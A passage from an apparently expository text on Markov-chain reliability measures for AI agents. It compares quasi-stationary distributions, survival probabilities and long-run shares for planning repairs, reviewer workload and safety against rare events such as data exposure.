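where γ is the probability of surviving one more step. As *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) notes, an agent that starts in μ survives k steps with probability γᵏ, so its failure rate is constant.

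For the agent that gets stuck with probability 10⁻⁶ per working step, μ gives Degraded a probability of almost exactly 1/11, and 1 − γ is about 9 · 10⁻⁷. An operator planning 10,000 steps can use both numbers directly, whereas the long-run share of Stuck is 1.

The agent that always restarts when degraded, and gets stuck in one restart out of ten, shows why μ and γ should be read together. Under its μ, Degraded has a share of only 4.8%, about half its share under the original policy. But γ is 0.9952, so nearly two in five agents are stuck after 100 steps.

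We can also get sound bounds on γ by choosing any positive number v(s) for each state that has not failed and computing (Qv)(s)/v(s). Because μQv = γμv, γ is a weighted average of these ratios and lies between the smallest and the largest. With v = 1 for Working and 0.904 for Degraded, the ratios are 0.9952 and about 0.99558. The smaller ratio implies that an agent that starts in Working avoids Stuck for 100 steps with probability at least 0.9952¹⁰⁰, or 61.8%. The exact value is 62.2%.

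Once people repair stuck agents, the chain has no permanent failures, and the usual definition of a quasi-stationary distribution no longer applies. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to such chains if they are time-reversible, and gives counterexamples for those that are not. The example component with repairs qualifies, because Degraded and Stuck each have moves only to and from Working. It would not qualify if repaired agents had to pass through a separate set-up state before returning to Working.

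### Questions that call for a long-run share

A long-run share is the right measure when people repair failures, the agents run for many mixing times, and the harm is proportional to the time spent in a bad state. Availability, the fraction of time a service works, is the standard example. The error rate of an agent that handles a steady stream of requests is another.

The workload on human reviewers also depends on long-run averages. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that begin in Working, get stuck with probability 10⁻⁶ per working step and take 1,000 steps to repair on average. In the long run, about 91 agents are degraded and 0.9 are stuck at any time, and one gets stuck about once every 1,100 steps. These averages hold even if the agents fail together, for example because they share an outside service, but the number of reviewers needed at the busiest moment does depend on whether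 they fail together. The number of degraded agents rarely exceeds 120 if the agents are independent, but it is either 0 or 1,000 if they all degrade together.

Wang and colleagues point out that availability, reliability and safety need separate measures because they can conflict. Stopping an agent, for example, may keep it safe but prevent it from finishing its task. A long-run share is a poor measure of safety when a single event does the damage. The agent that exposes confidential data in Breach met its limit of one step in a million, but if it starts in Working and runs for a million steps, it has a 60% chance of exposing data at least once.
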